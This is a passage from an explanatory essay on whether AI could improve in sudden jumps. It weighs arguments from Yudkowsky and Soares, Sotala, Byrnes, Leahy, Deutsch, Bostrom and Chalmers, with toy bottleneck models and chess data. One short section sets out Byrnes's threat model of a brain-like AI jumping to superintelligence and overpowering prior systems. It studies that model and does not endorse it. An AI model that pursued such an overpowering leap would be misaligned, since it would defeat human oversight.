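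Vinding also dates the leap much later than the split from chimpanzees. Early humans probably had about the same potential to learn mathematics as people today, but nobody around them could teach it. The leap came between early and modern humans, as tools and knowledge improved each other over thousands of years. Human power therefore grew mainly through what people passed on to each other, and he concludes that a better design is unlikely to give one machine a comparable lead over everyone else.

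The long delay before farming and cities supports his dating. One of his examples has not held up, because chimpanzees' apparent advantage over humans in working memory disappeared when people practised the task. His argument doesn't depend on that example, though.

Yudkowsky considered a similar objection in 2013. He accepts that the more credit for the Moon landing goes to writing and large populations, the less remains for better brains. But he thinks these causes depend on each other. He argues that even if chimpanzees could pass skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years.

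He also asks how far past the threshold people are. They share ideas slowly, through speech and writing, and might be only 1% of the way to perfect sharing. But he notes that the first 1% could matter more than the other 99%. For example, a thousand individuals who share a little might outdo a hundred million who share nothing, while a thousand who share perfectly might do worse than a hundred million who share a little. He doubts this because the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than writing or speech had, long after people first began to accumulate knowledge.

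Whether the human leap was a change from nothing to something, as Vinding says, depends partly on how one describes it. Every new ability is absent before it appears, so an ability that nobody has yet would also be a change from nothing to something. His argument is strong against an AI repeating the leap that humans made, since AI systems start with human language and science, but it is weaker against a different kind of leap, which the next section discusses.

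### Thresholds in unknown places

Yudkowsky and Soares restate the case more cautiously in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book. They argue that our ancestors' brains grew larger and better in small steps, yet a huge gap in ability still opened, which looks to them like evidence of at least one threshold. This version of the case no longer relies on the returns to brain growth.

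They don't claim to know what the threshold was. It may have been communication, abstract thought, a mixture of abilities that all had to be good enough together, or something nobody has considered. So they can't say how near AI is to a threshold. A model three or four times larger might be enough, or it might take a new design and ten years of research. They also concede that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some of both from the start.

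The comparison with brain size is less useful than it seems. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. That is more than three quadruplings, each proportionally larger than the growth from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's. So quadrupling a network's size can't be enough by itself, at every scale, to produce a jump like the one from chimpanzees to humans.

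*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* also suggests that weak long-term memory and an inability to keep learning may be holding AI back, and that something could "click" once researchers fix them. This partly answers Pope's objection. If an AI system discards most of what it works out during a task, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies, then AI has a similar bottleneck. It is uncertain how much AI systems lose this way, and nobody has shown that the loss is close to the billionfold one Pope describes in evolution.

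The thresholds could be anywhere, so years of smooth progress are only weak evidence against this version of the argument. For the same reason, forecasters can't use it to predict when a jump would come or how large it would be. Yudkowsky and Soares think a jump is likely, but their wider warning about superintelligence doesn't depend on it. They argue that AI that improved slowly until it surpassed people would be just as dangerous. The possibility of a threshold matters to them mainly because a jump could leave less time to react.

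### Reasoning from one example

Evolution, which has no foresight, turned an ape's mind into a human one through small changes in a few million years, so any theory that rules out such a jump must be wrong. But a single example can't show how common these jumps are. Even if only a tenth of all routes to human-level intelligence included a jump, a single species would have a one in ten chance of having taken one of those routes.

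Other clever animals add a little evidence. The lineages of elephants, ravens and pilot whales separated from ours very long ago, and none has made a jump in intelligence like the human one. Either the jump is rare, or these animals have not come close to it, or they lack something else it requires, such as hands.

The human case is also subject to a selection effect. Intelligence may have failed to evolve on countless other planets, but only a species that became intelligent can ask how it did so. Yudkowsky draws on work by Hanson and by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom to ask what this bias could hide. For example, people might each try to pick two locks, where the first lock takes anything up to 200 hours, with every time equally likely, and the second anything up to 20. Only about one person in 2,000 would open both within two hours in total. Those who did would spend an average of 40 minutes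 on each lock, so they couldn't tell from their times that one is ten times as hard as the other.

If evolution had to pass several extremely unlikely steps to produce people, those people should find the steps spread fairly evenly across the history of life, hundreds of millions of years apart. Such a step is unlikely to fall in the few million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo sapiens*, so Yudkowsky concludes that this last stretch was probably about as easy as it looks. An improbable step could still lie further back, perhaps between spiders and lizards.

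The selection effect doesn't explain why the human leap was so fast, since a species that had become intelligent very gradually could ask the same questions. But because of this effect, we can't infer from our own existence how many lineages, on Earth or elsewhere, kept getting cleverer without ever making a sudden jump.

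## Why might intelligence rebuilt by design go through several steps?

Even if the human leap is a fair guide to AI, it is an example of only one leap. The argument for several leaps depends on limits that evolution could not remove from brains but that engineers might remove one after another. This section reconstructs that argument from the work of several writers, since none of those discussed here states all of it.

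1. Evolution could only modify brains that already worked, and bodies limited what it could change.
2. Some of those limits hold back what people can think and learn.
3. Designers of a digital mind can lift limits that evolution could not.
4. When they lift a limit that is holding a mind back, its capability may jump.
5. They will lift different limits at different times.
6. An intelligence rebuilt by design may therefore go through several steps.

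The first three premises are fairly safe. Evolution can't scrap a design and start again, because every intermediate animal has to survive and breed. In giraffes, for example, a nerve that controls the voice box runs from the brain down the neck, around an artery near the heart and back up. The detour lengthened along with the neck, whereas an engineer would have rerouted the nerve.

The fourth and fifth premises are the weak points. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* comes close to stating them when it suggests that any of a dozen factors could turn out to be the missing piece. But Yudkowsky and Soares are listing possible sources of one jump, and they don't argue that AI would make a dozen jumps.

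### Six limits on brains

Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, lists advantages a mind running on a computer could have over a human one. Some come from better hardware, some from changing its own workings, and some from making copies that work together. He adds that a digital mind might avoid many of the biases in human reasoning. The table compares six limits on brains with what a digital system can do.

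| Limit | People | Digital system | Does AI have the advantage in 2026? | How the gain arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and birth canal | Brain of about 1,350 ml | No fixed size | Yes | By degrees |
| Energy | About 20 watts | About 700 watts for one AI chip, 100 million for a large data centre | Yes | By degrees |
| Speed of neurons | At most a few hundred signals a second | Billions of cycles a second | Yes | At once, then by degrees |
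| Loss of knowledge at death | Two or three decades to train each person | Minutes to copy a trained network | Copying, yes; lasting learning during use, only in part | Copying at once; merging what copies learn, unknown |
| Slow communication | About 39 bits a second in speech | A billion bits a second on an ordinary network link | In training, yes; between separate agents, mostly not | Unknown |
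| No access to one's own design | Nobody can edit their own neurons | Software can read and change its own files | In part | Depends on how well anyone understands the design |

Human birth is unusually dangerous, and a baby's unfused skull bones let the head squeeze through the birth canal. But much of the brain's growth happens after birth, and human brains have shrunk a little since the late Stone Age, so the birth canal may not have determined their adult size. AI has never had a limit of this kind. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* cites an unofficial estimate that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters, which is 1,200 times as many as GPT-2 had four years earlier. Developers trained networks of many sizes in between, and each increase required more chips and more text, so the gain was gradual.

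The gain from using more energy may also come gradually, because companies take years to build and connect each new data centre. A 100-megawatt data centre draws as much power as five million brains, though it doesn't do the thinking of five million people. The gain could still arrive suddenly for one kind of AI, through what Sotala calls a hardware overhang. If software develops more slowly than hardware, far more computing power may exist than the first digital mind needs. If that mind needed only a thousandth of its developers' machines, they could run a thousand copies on the first day. Nobody knew in 2012 how large an overhang to expect, since the estimates Sotala collected of the computing power needed to run a mind ranged from 10¹¹ to 10²⁵ operations a second.

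A processor cycles roughly ten million times as fast as a neuron can fire, but a language model needs billions of operations for every word, so output speed is a fairer comparison. People speak about 150 words a minute, while language models often write 50 words a second or more, which is at least twenty times as fast. Sotala points out that even a 10% lead in speed gives a mind more than an extra month each year. Speed is little use to a system that can't do the task, but once its other abilities are good enough, it gains the whole speed advantage at once.

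Adding processors doesn't always add speed. By Amdahl's law, if *n* processors can share a fraction *f* of a job, the job runs 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast as on one processor. If they can share 90% of it, a thousand processors make it run 9.9 times as fast, and no number can make it run more than ten times as fast. The extra processors can still help a mind take more into account at once, which Sotala compares to a larger working memory.

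When a person dies, most of what they learned is lost, and a replacement takes decades to raise and educate. But once one copy of a network can do a job, every copy can. *Digital Minds* quotes Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's argument that the number of digital minds could therefore grow exponentially until it reached some other constraint.

AI in 2026 has only part of this advantage. Most language models' parameters don't change after release. The models can keep notes and read them later, but they don't learn on the job as an employee does. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes billions of human-like minds that copy and merge everything they learn, and expects them within a decade or two. If 10,000 copies each worked for a day and could merge all they learned, each would gain 27 years of experience overnight. If merging kept only 1% of that experience,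 each would gain 100 days. The benefit could come suddenly or gradually, depending on how well the first method of merging worked.

Communication could, in theory, improve as dramatically. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speech carries about 39 bits a second in a wide range of languages, so an ordinary network link carries about 25 million times as much. But the receiver also has to understand what is sent. Sotala traces much human misunderstanding to people attaching different concepts to the same words, a problem that copies of one mind would largely avoid. AI agents that work together still mostly exchange text, but a form of direct sharing already exists in training, where many copies of a network process different data and combine their adjustments after every batch.

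The last limit is the hardest to judge. A digital mind could make thousands of copies of itself, try a different change on each and delete the ones that did no better. Sotala thinks the gain from such changes depends on whether intelligence has a compact theory or is a collection of special tricks. A compact theory might allow one very large improvement, while tricks would have to be improved one by one. As evidence that better methods can bring large gains, he cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times as fast in 2003 as in 1988. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms for about 43,000. The gain from algorithms averages only a doubling every year, so it needn't have included a jump. The section on AI that improves AI discusses what happens when each improvement helps produce the next.

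Sotala also discusses the objection that companies and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any person, so digital minds would add only more of the same. He answers that an organisation can add people but can't make one train of thought run faster, and that it becomes less efficient as it grows, partly because its members pursue their own interests. His answer shows that digital minds could do things no organisation can, but not that they would begin doing them suddenly.

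### The weakest of three components

AI already has the first three advantages in the table and can copy itself. These can lead to another step only if a bottleneck elsewhere is keeping AI from using them fully. A bottleneck is a component that limits the whole system while its other parts could do more.

Suppose a system needs reasoning, memory and knowledge, and its output equals its lowest score among the three. In this example, which uses invented scores, reasoning improves by five points a year, memory by one and knowledge by two, until developers remove the limit on memory in year six.

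| Year | Reasoning | Memory | Knowledge | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 18 | 40 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 19 | 42 | 15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 44 | 20 |
| 3 | 25 | 21 | 46 | 21 |
| 4 | 30 | 22 | 48 | 22 |
| 5 | 35 | 23 | 50 | 23 |
| 6 | 40 | No limit | 52 | 40 |

Reasoning is the bottleneck for the first two years, so output grows by five points a year. Then memory becomes the bottleneck, and output grows by one point a year. Up to year five, smooth improvement has changed the slope of output but has not made it jump. While every component improves at a steady rate, a new bottleneck can only slow growth, because it must be improving more slowly than the previous bottleneck, which has just overtaken it. Growth speeds up only if a component begins to improve faster, for example because researchers start to focus on it.

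Removing the memory limit all at once raises output from 23 to 40, a discontinuity of 16 years by AI Impacts' method. If developers instead improved memory by four points a year, output would rise to 27, then 31, then 35, which is another change of slope.

The size of the step depends on how far the other components have got ahead of the limiting one. If developers had removed the limit in year three, output would have risen from 20 to 25, no faster than it was growing at the start. Waiting until year six made the step larger. A hardware overhang works the same way, since computing power can build up for years while software is the bottleneck.

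A second step requires a second bottleneck. After year six, reasoning limits output again until year ten, when it catches up with knowledge at 60 points. Removing the limit on knowledge before then would not raise output. Removing it in year fifteen would raise output from 68 to 85 in a year when the old trend would have added two points. That would put output 7.5 years ahead of the old trend, a discontinuity too small for AI Impacts to count.

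Components can also make up for one another, as when a language model with a poor memory uses written notes. If output were the average of the three scores, and memory jumped to 52 in year six, output would rise from 36 to 48. The old trend was about 2.7 points a year, so the discontinuity would shrink from 16 years to 3.5. A large step therefore requires a component that nothing else can replace.

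### Is today's AI missing something?

Steven Byrnes studies the brain in order to make future AI safe. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models lack such a component, a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that he thinks people have.

Byrnes concludes from the human cortex that a powerful learning method remains undiscovered. The cortex has about 100 million repeated units with much the same layers, and he believes it starts out as a more or less uniform learning system. The instructions for building the whole brain fit into a fairly small genome, and he shares Yudkowsky's view that a small change to an ape's brain opened up many new fields. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but nobody has turned one into a program that can do what the cortex does.

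He expects little warning before the jump. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but, he thinks, limits them to roughly what humans already know. An AI that learned as a brain does would have to start from nothing. He compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. He argues that it takes a lot of work to get such a program to play as well as a skilled human, but very little more to get it well past that level.

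Byrnes therefore thinks developers would do nearly all the work before a brain-like AI could do anything that language models can't. He guesses that getting from there to superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years. He says *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress in language models, allows millions of person-years for the same gap. He also guesses that a single gaming graphics chip could be enough to train a human-level system, though he doesn't defend that figure in the post.

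Byrnes asks anyone who expects a smoother path what bottleneck would let the new kind of AI do impressive things but keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. Scale, speed and copying can't be that bottleneck if they are easy to add, and he says he can't think of anything that could. If developers did get stuck on a detail, he expects them to find the answer among the 100,000 or so papers that neuroscientists have already written.

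One possible reason is that the first brain-like system might be inefficient. It might need a thousand times as much computing power as a brain to do the same work, and closing that gap could take years. Companies would presumably run it on their largest clusters long before anyone could run it on a gaming computer. They could also combine an unfinished version with language models and profit from the parts that already worked. Developers would then find the missing component gradually, as Christiano expects of useful improvements in general. Even a simple idea doesn't guarantee quick progress. The basic recipe for a language model would fit in a short manual, but making good ones took years of research and enormous computers.

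The brain's evolution also suggests that partial versions can be useful, because evolution had to build the cortex through small changes, few of which could have done much harm. But engineers who copy a finished design don't have to go through the same stages. Modern watches came after centuries of cruder clocks that all told the time, yet someone copying a modern watch part by part would have nothing that worked until nearly the end.

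Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden advances that could have come many years earlier. His exceptions include wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. In a note added in July 2026, he says the long series of improvements to language models is no guide to brain-like AI. He thinks the series, to the extent that it is real, comes from those models' dependence on data and computing power.

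Other researchers also suspect that something is missing, but they don't share his account of it. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that making language models larger will stop working soon. But it quotes Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, as saying that scaling alone won't reach human-level AI. It also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks the field has returned to an "age of research".

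A narrower candidate is continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills during use. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Patel called its absence a major bottleneck that would last for years, and that Sutskever agreed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied that the problem may be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The step model depends more on how continual learning comes than on when. The step could be small if the problem is easy and developers solve it before other abilities get far ahead, but a hard problem could leave time for a large gap to build up.

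Even if Byrnes is right about the missing component, his argument favours one enormous step over several, because an AI that gained it would already have speed, copying and as many artificial neurons as its hardware allowed. He argues that even if the rise came in two, three or five steps, at least one would be large enough for the new AI to overpower everything that came before, but this is not a reason to expect several steps.

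### Leahy's phase changes

Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, describes a series of steps in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Connor Leahy on AI Progress, Chimps, Memes, and Markets* (2023). He begins with brain size. He sees the human brain as essentially a larger chimpanzee brain, selected so strongly for size that childbirth became dangerous. In his account, once one head could hold no more, people added thinking capacity by working in groups instead.

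Memes came next, in the biologist Richard Dawkins's original sense of ideas that spread and evolve. As in Pope's account, ideas improve far faster than genes. Leahy therefore calls humans an intermediate stage, partly animal and partly dependent on ideas. He sees AI as the next stage because it is entirely software, and it could rewrite the design of its own network. It can also learn what people needed thousands of years to work out. Leahy agrees with his host that an AI might not need a society, since its developers can enlarge the model instead.

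Some of his evidence is weak. He relies on a sudden increase in art and tools after some 70,000 years of handaxes, but Scerri and Will dispute that kind of revolution. He also says that chimpanzees have far better short-term memories than people, but practice removed that difference. The move from human culture to software has at least partly happened, because language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing, so if it was a step, it can't be counted as a future one.

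Leahy says that as AI networks grow, their average error falls along a smooth curve, but individual tasks can go from almost complete failure to success over a small range of sizes. He regards the smooth curve as the sum of thousands or millions of S-curves, one for each small ability. He also expects larger phase changes because he thinks intelligence reinforces itself as ideas build on ideas.

However, a sum of many S-curves is usually smooth. If an AI masters ten new tasks a month on a test of 1,000 pass-or-fail tasks, its score rises by one percentage point a month, even though each task flips abruptly from fail to pass. For the total to jump, hundreds of tasks would have to flip together, which would probably require a shared bottleneck. Leahy's S-curves show that abrupt changes are common on a small scale, but they don't by themselves predict a step in overall capability.

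He also thought in 2023 that a strong form of artificial general intelligence was two to five insights away, each about as hard as inventing the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. He thought researchers who looked in the right places could find all five in a year, though it could also take much longer. He wouldn't say what the insights were because he feared speeding up dangerous work, so nobody else can check how many of them researchers have found since.

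### Earlier series of steps

If intelligence has already grown through several steps, further steps would be less surprising. Max Bennett, an AI entrepreneur who taught himself neuroscience, describes five breakthroughs in *A Brief History of Intelligence* (2023).

| Breakthrough | First to have it | New ability |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Early animals with matching left and right sides | Turning towards good things and away from bad ones |
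| Reinforcing | Early vertebrates | Learning by trial and error |
| Simulating | Early mammals | Imagining situations that aren't present |
| Mentalising | Early primates | Modelling what others know and want |
| Speaking | Humans | Sharing imagined situations through language |

In *BI 181 Max Bennett* (2023), an interview on Brain Inspired, Bennett explains the first breakthrough with a nematode, a tiny worm with 302 neurons. It usually reaches food by moving forward when the smell gets stronger and turning when it gets weaker, even though it can't form a picture of the world. When researchers put a strip of copper, which is mildly toxic to nematodes, in the way, the worm weighs the risk against the smell and is more likely to cross if it is hungry or the smell is strong.

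Bennett sees the whole series of breakthroughs as brains gaining new sources of learning. The third best illustrates how removing one limit in the three-component model could bring several abilities. He says that mammals, unlike most other vertebrates, can plan by imagining possible futures, recall particular events, and learn from what would have happened if they had acted differently. He traces all three abilities to simulation, which he links to the neocortex, a brain structure that appeared in mammals.

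In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described a longer series of eight transitions, from the first groups of self-copying molecules to human societies with language. The series includes the origins of cells with a nucleus, many-celled organisms, and colonies such as those of ants. After many of the transitions, units that once reproduced alone could do so only as part of a larger whole. Several transitions also changed how information passes from one generation to the next. Copying a skill directly from one mind to another would be a further change of this kind, so the series appeals to people who expect AI to bring new steps.

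But biologists compile such lists with hindsight. Any record, even one of gradual change, has five largest changes, and a biologist who knows the outcome can choose the ones that led to humans. Bennett's five breakthroughs and the five transitions described in The Conversation cover much the same history but divide it differently. Szathmáry himself revised the list of major transitions in 2015. He stopped listing the origin of sex separately and added the origin of plastids, the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis.

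Bennett's interviewer raised a similar doubt when he asked why there were five steps. Bennett calls his series a "first approximation" and says it would be ridiculous to claim that brains didn't change in the roughly 350 million years between the first vertebrates and the first mammals, though he is struck by how little they changed. He also recalls an earlier neat series, Paul MacLean's "triune brain", which divided the human brain into a reptilian core, an emotional layer from early mammals and a reasoning layer on top. The idea became famous, but neuroscientists have largely abandoned it, partly because lizards turned out to have structures related to the supposedly mammalian layer.

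A fairer test would set a measure of capability and a minimum step size before anyone looked at the record. Neither Bennett nor Maynard Smith and Szathmáry did this, because they were describing changes in organisation. Their lists weaken the claim that minds can change qualitatively only once, but they give little evidence of how suddenly capability rose each time. The gaps between transitions were often hundreds of millions of years.

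### How many steps should we expect?

The three-component model suggests that each candidate would produce a step only if it became the bottleneck, the other components got well ahead of it, and developers removed it more or less outright. If, for illustration, the chances of these conditions are 70%, 70% and 60%, each given the ones before it, the chance of a step is about 30%.

If there are six candidate steps, each with an independent 30% chance of happening, the chance that none happens is 0.7⁶, or 12%. The chance that exactly one happens is 6 × 0.3 × 0.7⁵, or 30%. That leaves a 58% chance of two or more steps, even though each candidate will probably fail.

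| Assumptions | Chance of two or more steps |
|---|---|
| Six independent candidates at 30% each | 58% |
| Even odds that all six have a 50% chance or all six have a 10% chance | 50% |
| All six happen or none does, with a 30% chance that they do | 30% |
| Three independent candidates at 30% each | 22% |
| Six independent candidates at 12.6% each | 17% |
| Twelve independent candidates at 10% each | 34% |

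The least believable assumption is that the candidates are independent. Whether intelligence has a compact theory, for example, would affect several of them at once. In the second row, each candidate still has a 30% chance on average, but the forecaster doesn't know whether intelligence generally grows in jumps or smoothly. In the third row, either all of the candidates occur or none do.

Shared causes can also merge steps. If each of three inventions lifted two limits, the six candidates would become three, and the chance of two or more steps would fall to 22%. It would also be 22% if AI has already gained three of the six advantages. The 12.6% row assumes a 30% chance, instead of 70%, that developers get well ahead on everything else. The last row uses a dozen candidates, the number Yudkowsky and Soares mention, but gives each a smaller chance.

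Timing matters as well. If researchers found Leahy's five insights within one year, a yearly chart would show a single jump instead of five.

Of the six advantages in the first table, AI already has size, energy and speed, which leaves lasting learning, direct communication and redesign of its own workings as candidates for further steps. Lasting learning and direct communication may be a single candidate, since a good way to merge what different copies have learned would provide both. If two independent candidates each have a 30% chance of producing a step, there is a 51% chance of at least one more step but only a 9% chance of two. A forecaster who expects several more steps needs higher odds for each candidate or additional candidates, such as the missing component that Byrnes describes.

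## Is there a further step above the human level?

Better learning, communication or self-redesign can bring further steps only if a level of ability above the human one is possible. David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who pioneered quantum computing, thinks no such level exists. In his view, once a mind can create any explanation, other minds can surpass it only in speed and memory. Nick Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers think there is far more room for improvement above the human level.

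### The jump to universality

Roman numerals had no standard letter for a number larger than M, a thousand, so anyone who wanted to write a million had to repeat M a thousand times or invent a new symbol. People can now write any whole number with ten digits and a rule that a digit's place determines its value. Deutsch calls a change like this a jump to universality. No later system can express whole numbers that ours can't, although it might express them more briefly.

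Computers made a similar jump. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, by following a fixed table of rules. One table might add numbers and another sort names. Turing showed that a single machine could read any other machine's table from the tape and follow it, so it could do whatever the others could. Scientific American's *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* explains that such a universal computer can perform any algorithmic process, given the right program and enough memory and time.

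A person with enough paper can follow any table of rules line by line, so if an AI is a program, a person could in principle carry out every step of its thinking. Deutsch (2019) concludes in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that human brains can think anything an artificial general intelligence can, limited only by speed and memory, which technology can equalise.

Carrying out steps isn't the same as understanding them, so Deutsch needs a second claim, about explanations. He defends it in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be as far beyond people as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if the only problem is that our brains are too slow or too small, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper already do. If no such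 help could ever be enough, then Rees is saying that the world can't be explained, which Deutsch considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

In the podcast episode *David Deutsch*, Deutsch considers whether another mind could have a special organ of insight that people lack. He argues that such an organ could only exchange signals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial device that computed the same signals would give the ability to anyone.

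Deutsch therefore expects one more step in AI, when a machine first becomes able to create explanations, and no further difference in kind after that. He doesn't count better imitation of people as progress towards that step. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he would accept a system as generally intelligent if it solved quantum gravity and explained why it chose the problem and how it found the answer. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had proposed that test.

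He also thinks such a jump can happen without any immediate gain in power. He argues in his 2019 essay that early people already had the creativity to explain things, but for hundreds of thousands of years they used it to copy their elders, in societies that suppressed anything new. This would help explain why farming and cities came so late. This account is hard to check, because the suppression of ideas leaves few traces in the ground.

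### In principle and in practice

A person could, in principle, run GPT-3 by hand. The network does roughly two calculations per parameter, or about 350 billion, for each word or piece of a word. At one calculation a second, without sleep, a person would need about 11,000 years to produce each one. Deutsch could fairly call this a limit of speed, but for a forecaster's purposes, someone that slow can't do the task.

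Deutsch mentions the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and accepts that nobody could solve many cases of it within the age of the universe. Thirty cities allow about 4.4 × 10³⁰ round trips. A computer that checked a billion a second would need 140 trillion years, and one a million times faster would still need 140 million. But a method from 1962, which builds the answer up from the best routes through smaller groups of cities, takes only about a trillion steps, which the slower computer would finish in about 16 minutes.

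So a better idea can help far more than a million-fold gain in speed, and an AI that found such ideas sooner than people would be much more capable on the same hardware. But people did find this one, and a student can learn it in an afternoon, as Deutsch would expect of any good explanation.

One reader of *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* wrote that as a small child he could have learned to manipulate the symbols used in semiconductor physics without knowing why he was doing it. With a gradually enhanced brain he might come to understand anything, but he couldn't explain it to his present self. Another reader pointed out that if there were something no human could think of, no human could name it. Our successes so far therefore can't prove that humans can understand everything.

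Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch whether adults at the lowest level of literacy could have invented quantum computing. In a survey Patel cited, between 21% and 24% of American adults fell in that level, where people struggle to total a bank deposit slip. Deutsch said that, brain damage aside, they could in principle, because what they lack is knowledge, a suitable culture or the wish to learn, all of which he counts as software. Patel replied that identical twins raised apart have IQ scores that correlate at about 0.8, which suggests a difference in hardware. Deutsch answered that people may treat such twins alike in some way that researchers haven't measured.

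That answer is strained, and even if it is right, it doesn't refute the step model. If software alone can explain the gap between someone who can't add up a deposit slip and someone who founds a new branch of physics, it could also explain a gap between the best physicists and an AI. Deutsch is also comparing what minds could do with unlimited time and help, while real tasks have deadlines.

### Faster, more numerous or better

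In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three ways for a mind to surpass people. As *Superintelligence 5* summarizes them, a speed superintelligence does what a person does but faster, a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence does things that people can't do in practice at all. Each kind could eventually build the other two, so all three could indirectly achieve the same things, even though they differ in what they can do directly.

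*On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes Bostrom as saying that a digital copy of a human brain running a million times as fast would do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, objects that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, reply that the possibility of copying a human brain weakens this objection. Such a copy would already have human abilities, such as playing chess, before it was sped up.

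Adding workers helps less than making each one faster. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact online. Someone who works ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once finish only a little sooner than one. In the discussion below that post, a commenter says he counted major advances in four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He thinks the number of scientists rose about as much, so the total rate of advances hardly changed. He blames a shortage of attention, because researchers can't read most of what others publish.

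A physicist in the same discussion instead blames the difficulty of the problems. The first experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, were fairly simple, but each of his own experiments had to be much harder than the last. Copies of one mind that shared everything they read might overcome any limit on attention, but they would still face the same hard problems if the easy discoveries have run out.

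Quality is the most important of the three for the step model and the hardest to define. Bostrom compares people with other animals and with people who lack a particular mental ability. For example, some people can't recognise faces and have to identify friends by their hair, voices and clothes, which is slower and less reliable. An AI might have a built-in ability to write programs or prove theorems that is as good as most people's ability to recognise faces, whereas people have to rely on slow general reasoning for these tasks.

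Deutsch could describe this example as a difference in speed, since the person who can't recognise faces eventually succeeds. In cases like this, much of the disagreement is about words. The disagreement is real only if some ideas would stay beyond people however much time and help they had. Nobody has produced such an idea, and it isn't clear how anybody could. Deutsch's idea of a jump also resembles Vinding's argument that a species can gain language only once.

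### Chalmers on methods that can go further

Chalmers tries to show that there is room above people without saying what it contains. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), he uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human and "AI++" for one as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. The first stage of his argument has three premises:

1. If people create human-level AI, they will do it by an extendible method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems.
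2. They will be able to extend the method soon afterwards.
3. Extending it will produce AI+.

Having children isn't extendible in this sense, since parents can't get cleverer children by having more of them. Copying a human brain may not be either, because a more exact copy is only as clever as the original. Machine learning looks more promising, since developers can enlarge the network, lengthen the training or improve the learning rule.

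Walsh doubts the second premise because machine-learning systems often reach a level on a task that no amount of adjustment improves, and a system that gets better at recognising speech doesn't also get better at designing learning methods. The speech-recognition point matters less here, because people can extend the methods themselves. Walsh also says that recent gains in deep learning came largely from bigger networks and more data, which is the kind of extension Chalmers had in mind.

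The argument still doesn't show how far a method can be extended. Walsh sees no reason to think that people are near the limits of intelligence, or that those limits are far above us. A supporter of Chalmers can answer that it would be a strange coincidence if the limit fell exactly at the human level, since energy and childbirth helped determine the size of our brains. Deutsch can explain such a limit without coincidence, because if explanation has a universal level, all methods that work will reach the same ceiling, just as any complete way of writing whole numbers covers the same numbers. But this ceiling applies only to what a mind can eventually explain, so a developer could still extend speed, memory and skill.

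### How wide is the human range?

Games offer some evidence about what happens when machines pass people. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first complete chess program to 1957. It played like a human beginner. The best program's rating didn't pass the best human's until 2006, nine years after Deep Blue beat the world champion in a match. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) cover two other games, and AI Impacts gives briefer figures for the computer game StarCraft and ImageNet, a test of labelling photographs.

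| Task | Time to cross the human range | Further progress recorded by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Draughts | About 38 years, beginner to superhuman | 13 years, ending in perfect play in 2007 |
| Chess | About 49 years, beginner to superhuman | 14 years, with no known upper limit |
| Go | More than 30 years, beginner to superhuman | 3 years |
| StarCraft | About 20 years, beginner to high professional | Not given |
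| ImageNet | 3 years, untrained to trained human | Not given |

Chess programs kept improving at about the same rate after they reached the human level. Elo ratings measure chess skill, and a beginner has about 800 points. Programs gained about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006 and about 47 a year from then to 2020, when the best program was rated 3,558. The highest human rating on record was 2,882. With a gap of 676 points, the human would be expected to score about 2 out of 100 in a hundred-game match. These numbers are rough because the 1957 rating has no clear source and computers are rated mostly on games against other computers.

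The long crossing times are for whole fields of research, and a single system can cross much faster. In 2017 AlphaZero went from random moves to beating a leading chess program after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. That training run alone would have given a forecaster almost no warning, although the field as a whole had given decades. Crossing times also depend on which people the machine is compared with, as the short gap between untrained and trained humans on ImageNet suggests. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* adds that researchers often test programs only against experts, so for some tasks nobody knows when the machine passed a beginner.

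Deutsch wouldn't accept any of this as evidence of a mind above ours. He thinks chess programs improved because programmers narrowed the search to promising moves, whereas a general intelligence could decide to stop playing or invent another game.

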